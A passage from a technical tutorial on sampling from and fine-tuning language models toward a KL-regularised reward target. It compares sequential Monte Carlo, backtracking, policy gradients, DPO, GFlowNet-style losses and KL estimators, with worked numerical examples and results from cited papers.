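One time in 16, though, all four particles start with A, and no later step can produce BB, even though the values are exact. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by using Ŵ to choose tokens as well as to weight them. Their network scores every possible next token at once, and they pick each token with probability proportional to π0(a|s)Ŵ(sa). If Ŵ were exact, this would be the exact next-token rule, and a single particle would be enough.

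Because the last step uses the true reward, errors in Ŵ don't change the distribution that the method approaches as K grows. The product of the average weights from each step is also an unbiased estimate of Z, however poor Ŵ is. But a poor Ŵ makes the sampler copy the wrong particles, so it needs more particles for the same accuracy.

A common way to get the estimates is to fit a network to the weights of completions sampled from the prior. Zhao and colleagues instead propose contrastive training, which raises Ŵ on the openings of target samples and lowers it on openings that the current Ŵ makes too common. The target samples have to come from an approximate sampler, so good responses that are rare are a problem for both methods.

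### How small errors accumulate, and backtracking

The way to use Ŵ that takes the least compute is to write one response from left to right, choosing each token with probability proportional to π0(a|s)Ŵ(sa), without revising earlier ones. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this can fail badly. In their example of strings made from a, b and c, where a string passes if it has no c, suppose Ŵ is 20% too high whenever the latest letter is a, and otherwise exact. The sampler then picks a with probability 54.5% instead of 50%. In a 100-letter string, this adds about 4.5 extra a's, slightly less than one standard deviation. With 10,000 letters, the excess is about nine standard deviations, so the sampler's strings hardly overlap with the target's, although no estimate is off by more than 20%.

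Scores can also arrive too late to guide the choice of a token. Suppose Ŵ is correct except that it ignores the latest token. All candidates for that token then get the same score, so the one-pass sampler reproduces the prior. The next score reflects whether the choice was good, so a sampler that could delete tokens could use it.

Their algorithm, VGB, does this with a random walk over partial responses. At a partial response s, the walk stays put half the time. Otherwise it either adds a token a, with probability proportional to π0(a|s)Ŵ(sa), or deletes the last token, with probability proportional to Ŵ(s).

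This walk has the right distribution over complete responses even if Ŵ is wrong for partial ones. The partial and complete responses form a tree, in which the link between s and sa has weight π0(sa)Ŵ(sa). VGB chooses among the links at its current position in proportion to their weights. In the long run, such a walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response y has only one link, back to the text without its last token. If the sampler uses the true reward for y, that link has weight π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is the target probability times Z. Errors elsewhere in the tree affect only how long the walk takes.

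The walk is slow even when the values are exact. In the two-token example, adding a token to B has a total weight of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7.39 = 4.19, and deleting B also has a weight of 4.19. The walk is therefore as likely to go back as forward, so it needs roughly H² steps to cover a distance of H.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, if Ŵ is always within a constant factor of W, about H² steps bring the walk close to its long-run distribution. The walk may stop on an unfinished response, and restarting it until it stops on a complete one raises the total to about H³ steps. Making the walk spend more time on complete responses brings the total back to about H². If the estimates are accurate only on average, VGB is guaranteed only to give typical target responses a reasonable probability, and it may not match the target.

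In experiments, VGB stayed closer to the target than one-pass sampling on the strings without c, and its advantage grew with length. When a small model wrote Python test cases, an error measure for the distribution of their lengths was 70 (standard error 8) with VGB and 92 (standard error 7) with one-pass sampling. VGB did no better on the distribution of data types. The gains mostly required extra computation. The practical version also stopped at the first complete response, which the proof does not cover and which can bias the output.

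### The quadratic price of imperfect scores

Even with exact soft values, a sampler generally needs about n queries for a response of length n, because the target might be a single unknown string. Jerrum and Sinclair showed in 1989 that values within a constant factor of the truth are enough if the sampler makes about n² queries. In 2010, Hayes and Sinclair asked whether fewer queries would be enough.

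Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi proved that if the values are right only to within a constant factor, no sampler can be accurate to within 10 percentage points on every problem using substantially fewer than n²/log² n queries. In their proof, each target favours one of two first tokens, and a sampler can't tell which one from the approximate values without exploring far down the tree.

For a 500-token response, n² is 250,000, compared with 500 queries when the values are exact. Constants and logarithms could change this comparison a lot. Sequential Monte Carlo also does about n² work, but it can run many particles in parallel, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to n.

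Test-time training offers a way round the bound. In practice it means updating a model's weights while it works on a single problem, using feedback on its attempts. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi represent this by giving the sampler a known family of candidate distributions that includes the target. A simple version of their algorithm works by elimination:

1. Write text by sampling from the average of all the remaining candidates.
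2. Compare the average's probability for the text so far, and for each possible next token, with the probability that the approximate value implies.
3. If the implied probability is more than 2R times the average's, where R is the largest possible error factor, discard every candidate that is inconsistent with the value. Then start again.

Each surviving candidate gives the text at least twice the candidates' average probability. At most half of the candidates can do that, so each surprise at least halves their number, and a million candidates shrink to one after at most 20 surprises. The full algorithm avoids starting over and needs about n√log F queries for F candidates, multiplied by factors that depend on the vocabulary size and R. For a million candidates, √log F is only about 3.7. The advantage disappears when log F is as large as n².

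The result explains how learning during a problem could help, but it is not yet a practical method. The algorithm saves queries but not computation, because it has to go through the whole family of candidates. A neural network has too many possible weight settings to go through this way, and the true target may not be among the distributions the network can represent.

### How many particles are enough?

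Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the error of sequential Monte Carlo with N particles and H steps by

H √(C(D + 1)/N)

Here C is the largest ratio of the target's probability to the prior's for any next token, and D measures how far the scores distort the distribution of partial responses. Unlike the constant-factor assumption, D is an average, so a few bad scores on unimportant text have little effect.

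For 500 tokens, C = 2 and perfect scores, the bound requires 50 million particles to guarantee an error below 10 percentage points. That is far more than anyone would use, but the number needed does grow with length to some extent. The paper proves that standard sequential Monte Carlo needs at least on the order of √H particles for H tokens, even with perfect scores, because the particles compete for places at each resampling step. A variant that accepts or rejects each new token separately removes this problem. The paper also proves that, with imperfect scores, any method that never uses later scores to revise earlier choices needs at least log H/(4 log log H) particles. This limit is below one for 500 tokens, so it matters mainly in theory.

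Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure errors one step at a time instead. An exact W(s) equals the average of W one step later. They assume the estimates satisfy this rule to within a factor of 1 + ε at every step. Over T steps, the required work can be as large as some multiple of (1 + ε)^(2T/3). With 100 steps, that expression is about 2 for ε = 0.01, about 580 for ε = 0.1 and about 10²⁰ for ε = 1. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the work required by sequential Monte Carlo grows only as T², times a factor that depends on how sharply the scores can change in one step.

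This does not contradict the quadratic running time of backtracking with constant-factor errors, because Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the total error stays bounded. Without that assumption, a 10% error at each step can compound to a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100 steps.

Zhu and Lu also combine one-pass guidance with the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The sampler writes a whole response using the scores, then accepts or rejects it to correct for errors in the scores. The computation grows like T³, but halving the error adds only a fixed number of attempts, whereas under their bound for sequential Monte Carlo it doubles the number of particles. Metropolis–Hastings is therefore attractive when a developer needs high accuracy, and sequential Monte Carlo when speed matters and many processors are available.

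Golowich, Chen and colleagues ran experiments that support the theory when the aim is to match a distribution. They used one prompt to define the prior and another to define the target, so that they could compute exact values and add controlled errors. With 32 particles and a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the output was further from the target when the scores were less accurate or when the text from the two prompts differed more.

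On most problems in the Math500 benchmark, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles was at least as accurate as best-of-32. But when the researchers varied the sharpness of the scores on ten problems, accuracy was often higher with scores that distorted the distribution more. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong solutions more effectively but also lose some kinds of correct solution. That loss matters if the goal is to sample from the filtered model, though it may not if one correct answer is enough.

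### Comparing the methods

The table also lists one-pass guidance because developers often use it without correction. The compute figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and n is the response length.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Does it converge to π*? | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Rewards for complete responses | N responses | Only for special reward distributions | Overrated responses become common as N grows |
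| Soft best-of-N | The same | At most CV²/ε responses for an error of ε nats | Yes, as N grows | Rare, high-reward responses are missing |
| QAlign | The same, and a prior that can continue a given opening | One new ending per step, for an unknown number of steps | Yes, as the chain runs longer | The chain repeats one response or stays among poor ones |
| One-pass guidance | Scores for partial responses | n steps | Only if the scores are exact | A bias that grows with length |
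| Sequential Monte Carlo | Scores for partial responses and final rewards | Particles × n | Yes, as the number of particles grows | Most surviving particles share the same opening |
| VGB | The same, with scores within a constant factor | About n² to n³ steps | Yes, as the walk runs longer | The walk goes back and forth without finishing |
| Sampling with a known family of F candidates | The same, and a family that contains the target | About n√log F queries, but a search through the whole family | Yes, if the family contains the target | The sampler eliminates every candidate or settles on a wrong one |

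## Training a model to approximate the target

Training adjusts the network's weights until ordinary token-by-token generation comes close to π*, which avoids repeating a sampler's work for every response. Any measure of the gap between the model π and the target involves Z, which nobody can compute. Training methods therefore use a gradient that doesn't depend on Z, cancel Z between two responses, estimate it, or change the reward so that Z is known in advance.

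### Policy gradients

Since J(π) is β log Z minus β KL(π‖π*), and Z does not depend on the weights of π, the gradient of J is −β times the gradient of the reverse KL. Kruszewski and colleagues write it out for yes/no rewards, and the same formula holds for any reward:

∇J = average under π of [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)) − b] × ∇log π(y)

Moving the weights in the direction ∇log π(y) makes y more probable. The baseline b can be any number that is the same for all responses to the prompt. Since π's probabilities always add up to one, ∇log π(y) averages to zero under π, so b doesn't change the average gradient. But a good baseline makes the gradient estimates less noisy.

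PPO and GRPO both draw responses from the current model, compute the bracketed term for each, and update the weights accordingly. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, while GRPO uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. Including a response in its own group's average shrinks the expected gradient, by a quarter for groups of four, without changing its direction.

In the three-response example at β = 1, training starts at the prior, where the bracket without b equals the reward, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. The average under the prior is 0.40, so training makes A less likely and B and C more likely. At the target, the bracket without b equals the break-even reward, 0.869, for all three responses, so subtracting the average gives zero and training no longer changes their probabilities.

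The weakness of this approach is that the model learns only from responses it still produces. If it has almost stopped giving a good answer, that answer rarely appears in a group and so is rarely rewarded.

### Direct preference optimisation

When the data are comparisons between responses, a developer can skip both the reward model and the sampling. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, starts from the formula for the target, solved for the reward:

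r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log(π*(A|x)/π0(A|x)) − β log(π*(B|x)/π0(B|x))

Let m be the right-hand side with the unknown π* replaced by π, the model being trained. The predicted probability that people prefer A is then 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Training adjusts π to maximize the probability of the recorded choices, just as one would fit a reward model. The loss for a pair in which A won is log(1 + exp(−m)).

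The three-response example illustrates this. Under the target at β = 1, C's log-ratio is log(0.421/0.05), or 2.13, and A's is log(0.294/0.70), or −0.87. The difference of 3.0 equals the gap between their rewards, so the model predicts that C beats A 95% of the time.

Cancelling Z causes a problem when the comparisons don't cover every response. Suppose people compare only A and B, and B wins 73% of the time. The loss then fixes the odds of B to A at 0.97 to 1 but doesn't constrain the probability of C, so a model that produces C 1% of the time can have the same loss as one that produces it 99% of the time. A reward model would at least give C a score, though the score might be wrong.

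Unanimous comparisons cause another problem. If B beat A in every recorded pair, the loss keeps falling as m grows, and the best fit gives A a probability of zero. The rewards implied by such data are infinitely far apart, so no finite β keeps the model near the prior. In practice, developers stop training long before A's probability reaches zero.

### Fitting samples from the target

The forward KL, KL(π*‖π), is the average of log π* − log π over responses drawn from the target π*. Only the second term depends on the weights of π, so minimising the forward KL means maximising the average log-probability of those responses under π. This is the pretraining loss applied to samples from the target, which any of the samplers in the previous section can supply.

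When the reward is a yes/no check, a popular method is rejection sampling fine-tuning, which draws responses from the prior, discards those that fail and fine-tunes on the rest. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this minimises the forward KL to the filtered model, with each prompt weighted by Z(x), the fraction of the prior's responses that pass. A prompt that the prior passes half the time therefore counts 50 times as much as one that it passes 1% of the time, because it supplies 50 times as many training examples.

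Hard prompts also use up many draws. Khalifa and colleagues dealt with this by sampling from the model in training, which passes more often as it improves, and correcting for the mismatch. The update that reduces the forward KL is

average under π of [π*(y)/π(y) − 1] × ∇log π(y)

This has the form of a policy gradient in which the bracket measures how far the model under-produces y relative to the target. Computing π*(y) requires Z. For the filtered model, Z is the prior's pass rate, and one can estimate it from the same samples by averaging π0(y)/π(y) over them, counting failures as zero. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated Z from only four responses per problem, and using 128 responses from the prior instead brought no clear benefit. The ratio π*(y)/π(y) can be enormous for a response to which the model gives almost no probability, so they capped the bracket at 10.

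To see how the two directions of KL differ, suppose B and C pass a check, A fails, and training has drifted to a model that gives B 95% of the time. At β = 0.04, the target is practically the filtered model. The last two columns show the push on each response's score inside the network, which equals the response's probability times the difference between its bracket and the average bracket. A positive number makes the response more likely.

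| Response | Filtered model | Current model | Forward-KL push | Reverse-KL push, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fails) | 0 | 0.04 | −0.040 | −0.032 |
| B (passes) | 0.833 | 0.95 | −0.117 | +0.031 |
| C (passes) | 0.167 | 0.01 | +0.157 | +0.0015 |

The overall size of each column depends on the learning rate, so only the proportions within a column are informative. The forward KL mostly moves probability from B to C. The reverse KL mostly removes A and gives nearly all of A's probability to B, which the model already produces too often. If the network can represent the target, C eventually recovers under either method, though at small β the reverse KL may take too long.

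### Learning or estimating Z

Another family of methods comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which researchers developed to sample objects such as molecules in proportion to a reward. Their loss for one response is

(log Z(x) + log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β)²

If this is zero for every response, π is exactly the target. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reasoning models. A small network, trained alongside the language model, learns to predict log Z from the prompt. The paper sets 1/β to 15, so β is about 0.067.

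The learned Z turned out to be unnecessary. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.19% with the random numbers, compared with 35.61% with the learned network. Some individual benchmarks differed more, with the random version 8 points better on one and 5 points worse on another.

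Z matters so little here because it drops out of the average gradient when the responses come from the current model. Differentiating the squared loss for a sampled response gives twice the expression inside the brackets times ∇log π(y), and any constant inside the brackets averages out, just like a baseline. The average is therefore twice the gradient of the reverse KL, so FlowRL's loss pushes the model in the same average direction as a policy gradient with a KL penalty and the same β.

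The learned network's output was not close to log Z. FlowRL rescales the rewards in each group to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If half of the answers to a question are right, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1, and log Z is log(0.5e¹⁵ + 0.5e⁻¹⁵), or about 14.3. Liu and colleagues chose their random numbers to resemble the learned values, so those values must have been around 0.5. Early in training, when π is still close to π0, the constant that minimises the squared loss is the average of r/β. The rescaling has already set this average to zero, so the network was probably learning an unnecessary baseline.

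The network that estimates log Z also harmed training. In FlowRL's public training logs, the size of the gradient exceeded a million on 55 of 421 steps. Liu and colleagues replace the network with the average of r/β − log(π/π0) over the group of responses that training already samples. This average estimates J(π)/β, which is lower than log Z by KL(π‖π*). At the start of training in the three-response example, J(π)/β would be 0.40, while log Z is 0.869. The gap does no harm when the average serves as a baseline, and it disappears as the model approaches the target.

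GFlowRL reached 40.92% on the same benchmarks and trained stably on models with up to 235 billion parameters, on which FlowRL failed to converge. But GFlowRL also clips unusually large errors, and it scored 37.02% without clipping. Most of its advantage over random numbers therefore comes from the clipping rather than a better Z. The scores for FlowRL and the other baselines are identical to those in the FlowRL paper, so they probably don't come from new runs.

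Both methods divide the log-ratio by the length of the response, because the log-probabilities of long answers would otherwise dominate the loss, but this changes the target. Liu and colleagues show that if all responses have length L, the effective β is the nominal β divided by L. For 1,000-token answers and a nominal β of 0.067, the effective β is about 0.00007, so the target is effectively the filtered model. If lengths vary, the target also gives some lengths more weight than others. Suppose the prior passes 10% of the time, and half of its correct answers have 1,000 tokens and half have 2,000. The loss is zero when the model makes the short correct answers 4 times as likely as under the prior and the long ones 16 times, so long answers make up 80% of its output instead of 50%. Liu and colleagues regard the distortion as mild because answers to the same question usually have similar lengths.

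Since Z does not depend on the model being trained, one can also estimate it beforehand. *DISA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a 235-billion-parameter model to write eight answers to each prompt, estimates Z from their rewards and probabilities, then fits a small network to the estimates and freezes it. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 65.5% on mathematics benchmarks, against 64.8% for FlowRL. In another comparison in the paper, DISA scored 61.3% on the same benchmarks, so it is not clear which method is better.

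DISA's average fell to 37.1% when a much smaller model wrote the eight answers. This is hard to reconcile with the success of random numbers. It also seems at odds with the paper's proof that an error in Z that depends only on the prompt leaves the solution a stationary point, so training on fresh samples has no average tendency to move away from it. Noise may explain the drop. The random numbers were usually within 2 of their mean, while an estimate based on the probabilities of a few long answers can be wrong by many nats. The effect of such a large constant error averages out only over many samples, and each update uses few.

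### A reward with a known Z

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids the estimate by changing the reward. It replaces a response's reward with its quantile q, the share of the prior's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If there are no ties, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the prior, whatever the original rewards looked like: by definition, 30% of responses have a quantile below 0.3. Z is the average of exp(q/β) under the prior, so

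Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

Z is the same for every prompt. Training can then minimise the squared difference between q and β log(π/π0) + β log Z. An exact Z allows training on a fixed set of stored responses, even one per prompt, where errors in Z would not average out as they do with fresh samples.

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and the break-even reward β log Z is 0.77, so a response gains probability if it scores higher than 77% of the prior's responses. The best response becomes about 10 times as likely as under the prior, and the KL from the prior is 1.30 nats. This is close to best-of-10, which has a KL of 1.40 nats. For small β, the target behaves roughly like best-of-N with N = 1/β.

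Like any rank-based reward, the quantile guards against heavy-tailed errors, but it discards the size of reward differences. The developer also has to estimate q. If a response at the 90th percentile is compared with 20 responses from the prior, the estimate has a standard error of 0.067. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the response's weight by a factor of about two. The formula doesn't apply to yes/no checks, because they have only two possible results and so many responses tie. For these checks, Z is 1 − p + p exp(1/β), which requires only the prior's pass rate p.

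### When the network cannot represent the target

Lin and colleagues proved that, for some targets, no practical setting of the weights gives the right next-token probabilities. The best available model then depends on how one measures its difference from the target. Dymetman shows this with an example small enough to compute exactly.

A sequence has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The nine whose last token equals the first count as passing. The prior is a randomly generated model in which each token depends on all earlier ones, and about 35% of its samples pass. In the model being trained, the third token can depend on the second but not on the first, which is the token it must match for the sequence to pass.

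Dymetman trained this model to maximise J at a range of β values. As β fell, the pass rate approached 1. The entropy, a measure of variety equal to the average of −log π(y), fell from about 3.1 to 0.04. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0.

| β | Entropy | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
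| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The limited model can pass every time only if the second token determines the third. Each second token can then follow only one first token, so a model that always passes has at most three different sequences. The simplest way to do this is to repeat the first token twice. This explains the row at β = 0.2 and the loss of the other six passing sequences.

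It does not explain the collapse from three sequences to one. A model that produces 000, 111 and 222 in the prior's proportions passes every time, as does a model that always produces 000, but the first is closer to the prior, so its J is higher at every β. The last two rows must therefore be points where gradient ascent got stuck or slowed down. This reading is supported by another of Dymetman's experiments, in which the model could represent the target exactly but training from the prior still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

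The trade-off is easy to calculate with a uniform prior. The table compares the filtered model, which the limited network cannot represent, with three models that it can.

| Model | Pass rate | KL from the prior | J at β = 0.1 | KL(filtered‖model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 sequences equally | 33% | 0 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 000, 111 and 222 equally | 100% | 2.20 | 0.78 | infinite |
| 000 only | 100% | 3.30 | 0.67 | infinite |
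| Filtered model | 100% | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0 |

The reverse KL averages over the model's own output. A passing sequence that the model never produces adds no term, while each failure it produces adds about 1/β. When β is small, giving up six of the nine passing sequences therefore lowers the reverse KL if it eliminates the failures. The forward KL averages over the filtered model's output, so dropping even one passing sequence makes it infinite. Failures increase the forward KL only by taking probability away from passing sequences.

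In this version the forward KL is lowest when the model produces all 27 sequences equally often, so training changes nothing. To cover all nine passing sequences, the model has to allow every third token after every second token, so the third token matches the first only by chance. Dymetman's random prior gives nearly the same result. The best model by forward KL passes 39% of the time, barely more often than the prior. It is much closer to the filtered model, with a forward KL of about 1.0 instead of 6.3, but few users would accept a model that fails 61% of the time.

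Real language models can attend to the first token, so they don't have this limit. Their limits are in harder computations, such as predicting which opening of a proof leads to a solution. The example shows what each direction of KL does when a network can't match the target, but not how often this happens with large networks.

### Accuracy and variety in language models

Kruszewski and colleagues compared divergences on formal proofs, which the proof checker Lean can verify automatically. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems and kept 200 for testing. Besides the forward KL, they used α-divergences, which range from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. In effect, training raises the ratio π*(y)/π(y) to the power 1 − α. In the drifted example above, the ratio is 19 times as large for C as for B. At α = 0.9, that factor shrinks to its tenth root,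 about 1.3, so training weights a neglected correct answer almost the same as an overused one.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Forward KL | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

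As α rises, accuracy on one attempt rises and coverage over many attempts falls. GRPO without a penalty solved 11 fewer problems within 256 attempts than the prior did, and on one problem it gave the same proof all 16 times. The gains in coverage at low α are small. The model trained with α = 0.25 solved only four more problems than the prior, and each problem is worth half a percentage point.

These results are weaker evidence against the reverse KL than they look. The GRPO run that lost coverage had no KL penalty, so it was not minimising the reverse KL to any target. The run with β = 0.1 was minimising it, and did about as well as the forward KL. None of the models was near its target, either. On the first attempt, the filtered model would solve every problem that the prior ever solves, which is at least 86.5% of them, while the best trained model solved about 72%. Part of that gap is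 due to testing on unseen problems. The differences between methods may therefore come from the route that training takes rather than from what each network can represent. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by raising α gradually during training. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the route affects the result.

FlowRL is further evidence that the reverse KL need not destroy variety. Zhu and colleagues report that its solutions were markedly more diverse than those of PPO and GRPO, as judged by a language model, and more accurate on average. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL scored 35.6% in mathematics and GRPO 32.5%. Zhu and colleagues credit matching the reward distribution instead of maximising reward. But a policy gradient with the same KL penalty has the same target, so the benefit must come from other differences, such as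 the size of β, the rescaling and the division by length.

When Wang, Chen and colleagues ran both methods on that model themselves, the advantage in accuracy also shrank, to 33.2% against 32.8%. On a newer 4-billion-parameter model, FlowRL scored 64.8% and GRPO 49.4%. GSPO, which also maximises reward but clips whole responses instead of single tokens, reached 62.7%, so FlowRL's lead over GSPO was much smaller than its lead over GRPO.

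The difference in diversity held up better. A language-model judge rated the diversity of solutions from 1 to 5, giving the untrained 7-billion-parameter model 3.90, DISA 3.72, FlowRL 3.40 and GRPO 3.02. Such scores are comparable only within one paper, since Liu and colleagues' judge gave GRPO 1.21 on a scale of the same length.

The choice of divergence depends largely on how many attempts each question will get. In the Lean experiment, the prior overtook penalty-free GRPO at about 16 attempts. The reverse KL suits a product that shows one answer, preferably with β starting at a moderate value and then being lowered. A theorem prover that makes hundreds of attempts and can check each one loses little when an attempt fails, so the forward KL or a low α suits it better.

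## Checking how close a model has come to the target

The identity that gave the target also measures how far a trained model lies from it. J(π) equals β log Z minus β KL(π‖π*), so dividing by β and rearranging gives

KL(π‖π*) = log Z − J(π)/β

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) is one of several papers that state the gap in this form. A developer can estimate it in three steps:

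1. Draw responses to a prompt from the prior, average exp(r/β) over them, and take the log. This estimates log Z.
2. Draw responses from the trained model, average their rewards, and subtract β times the model's KL divergence from the prior. This estimates J.
3. Divide J by β and subtract the result from log Z. Repeat for other prompts and average.

Suppose training on the three-response example at β = 1 has produced a model that outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

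| Model | Expected reward | KL from the prior | J | KL from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Target | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0 |

The trained model gets far more reward than the target, but only by moving too far from the prior. A plot of reward against KL would not reveal this, because the model lies almost exactly on the curve of the highest reward possible at each KL, which is 2.301 at 1.61 nats. The model nearly matches the target for β = 0.67, but the developer chose β = 1.

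Z cancels when comparing two models, so the one with the higher J is closer to the target. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that J therefore sums up the trade-off between reward and KL in one number. A developer still needs Z to tell whether the better model is close enough to the target.

### Errors in log Z

Rare responses with high rewards can dominate Z. In the example, C supplies 42% of it, but ten draws from the prior miss C 60% of the time. When they do, the estimate of log Z is about 0.36 instead of 0.87, and the estimated gap is −0.33 nats. A KL divergence can't be negative, so a negative estimate means the sample was too small or the estimate of J is wrong.

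Samples that do include C usually give too high an estimate, but the errors don't cancel. A sample's mean weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, but its logarithm is too low on average because the log curve flattens as it rises. With ten draws, the estimates of log Z average 0.74, which makes the 0.18 gap look about a quarter of its true size. With 1,000 draws, the bias is negligible and the standard error is about 0.055 nats. If a real target lies 10 nats from the prior, even 10,000 draws will probably miss most of Z, and a model several nats from the target could appear to match it.

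Zhao and colleagues make the estimate err in the other direction by replacing one of the draws with an exact sample from the target, which makes responses with large weights too common. In the example, the estimates from ten responses then average 1.00, so the two methods bracket the true value of 0.87. If the bracket is wide, the developer should draw more samples. Rejection sampling can supply the exact sample when the target is not too far from the prior.

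They used this approach to measure how far small trained models were from their targets. The table compares PPO with the forward-KL method that Khalifa and colleagues used.

| Task | PPO, reverse KL | PPO, forward KL | Forward-KL method, reverse KL | Forward-KL method, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
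| Text leading to a given ending | 19.37 | 14.07 | 13.27 | 4.90 |

On the last two tasks, PPO finished further from the target than the forward-KL method did, even in reverse KL, the quantity PPO is supposed to minimise. PPO had therefore not found the best model available to it, at least if the two networks could represent the same distributions. On the last task, the forward-KL method had the advantage of learning from exact target samples.

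### Errors in the KL from the prior

J also depends on an estimate of KL(π‖π0), and any error in that estimate changes the measured gap by the same number of nats. The simplest estimator, K1, averages log(π/π0) over the model's own responses. It is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative. If a small sample from the model in the example contained only A, K1 would give −1.95.

Many training programs use K3 instead, which adds π0/π − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages to zero and ensures that no estimate is negative. But that average can depend on responses the model almost never gives. Suppose the prior gives some response 10% of the time and the trained model gives it once in a million. Unless that response turns up in the sample, K3 will be about 0.1 nats too low on average.

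*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews. K3 gave an estimate of 6.28 nats, while the others gave 6.76. In the gap test, this error would make the model look about half a nat closer to its target than it is. With one sample per prompt, K3 had a standard deviation of 2.54, compared with 0.16 for K1. K3 was least reliable on neutral and negative prompts, where GPT-2 often wrote negative reviews that the tuned model almost never wrote.

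Their own estimator adds up the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, using probabilities the networks already output. It is correct on average and never negative, and it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

A third estimator, K2, takes half the squared log-ratio. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes it as less noisy but biased. In the three-response example it converges to 2.63 nats instead of 1.61, so it is unsuitable for measuring large departures from the prior.

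A developer can train with one estimator and measure with another. For example, Shah and colleagues found that adding K3 to the reward made training collapse, so it is a poor choice there.

### Best-of-N, PPO, GRPO and DPO against the best possible curve

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* compares the rewards four methods reach with the highest reward achievable at each KL, on the same two tasks it used to test its estimators. It estimates the highest achievable reward by reweighting 10,000 responses sampled from the prior for each prompt. For safety, the prior was Zephyr-7B, and the reward model was trained on human safety preferences. For summaries, both the prior and the reward model were versions of Pythia-1B. The best-of-N runs used N from 1 to 10,000. The table gives the highest gain in reward over the prior within the KL range of the estimated curve, which extends to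 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summaries.

| Method | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible (estimated) | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

Best-of-N stayed on or near the curve throughout, while the three training methods fell well below it at every KL tested. Each training method was run with 13 to 18 combinations of settings on each task, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. The two highest-scoring PPO runs on summaries were excluded as too noisy, and the best remaining run gained 0.187.

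Best-of-N and the curve agree partly because of how the curve is estimated. At very small β, reweighting puts nearly all the weight on the best of the 10,000 responses, so the estimated limit nearly equals the reward of best-of-10,000. The comparison is more informative at a few nats, where the estimate of the curve is more reliable. The result there fits the calculation for normally distributed rewards, in which best-of-N comes close to the target. Getting near the top of the curve took almost 10,000 responses per prompt, which is far too many for ordinary use.

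The trained models are further from their targets than they appear from the percentages. A model's KL divergence from the target with the same KL from the prior equals the reward the model loses relative to the curve, divided by that target's β. With normally distributed rewards, a model that is 9 nats from the prior and gets 75% of the best possible gain at that distance is 4.5 nats from that target. An ideal model could get the same reward at about 5 nats from the prior.

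The shortfall may come from a structural limitation of these training methods, as the paper claims, but the comparison doesn't establish this. Best-of-N can score up to 10,000 responses with the reward model before returning one, whereas a trained model answers without it. GRPO learned from only 4 to 64 responses to a prompt at a time, and the paper suggests that too few samples may be part of the reason. DPO learned from the human comparisons used to train the reward model, so some of its shortfall may reflect disagreement between those comparisons and the reward model's scores.

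The results may also not carry over to much larger models, which could learn more general lessons from the same rewards. Repeating the training with five random seeds made little difference on the safety task, but that doesn't show how larger models would behave.

The choice of sequence-level KL also matters, because slight changes of style add up over a long response even if no reader would object to them. By contrast, the KL of best-of-N is at most log N nats, however long the response. Sequence-level KL is the right measure for the objective J, but when a model falls below the curve, its KL may come from harmless changes. Its answers aren't necessarily worse to read, especially since a learned reward can overrate bad answers.

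### Odds between pairs of responses

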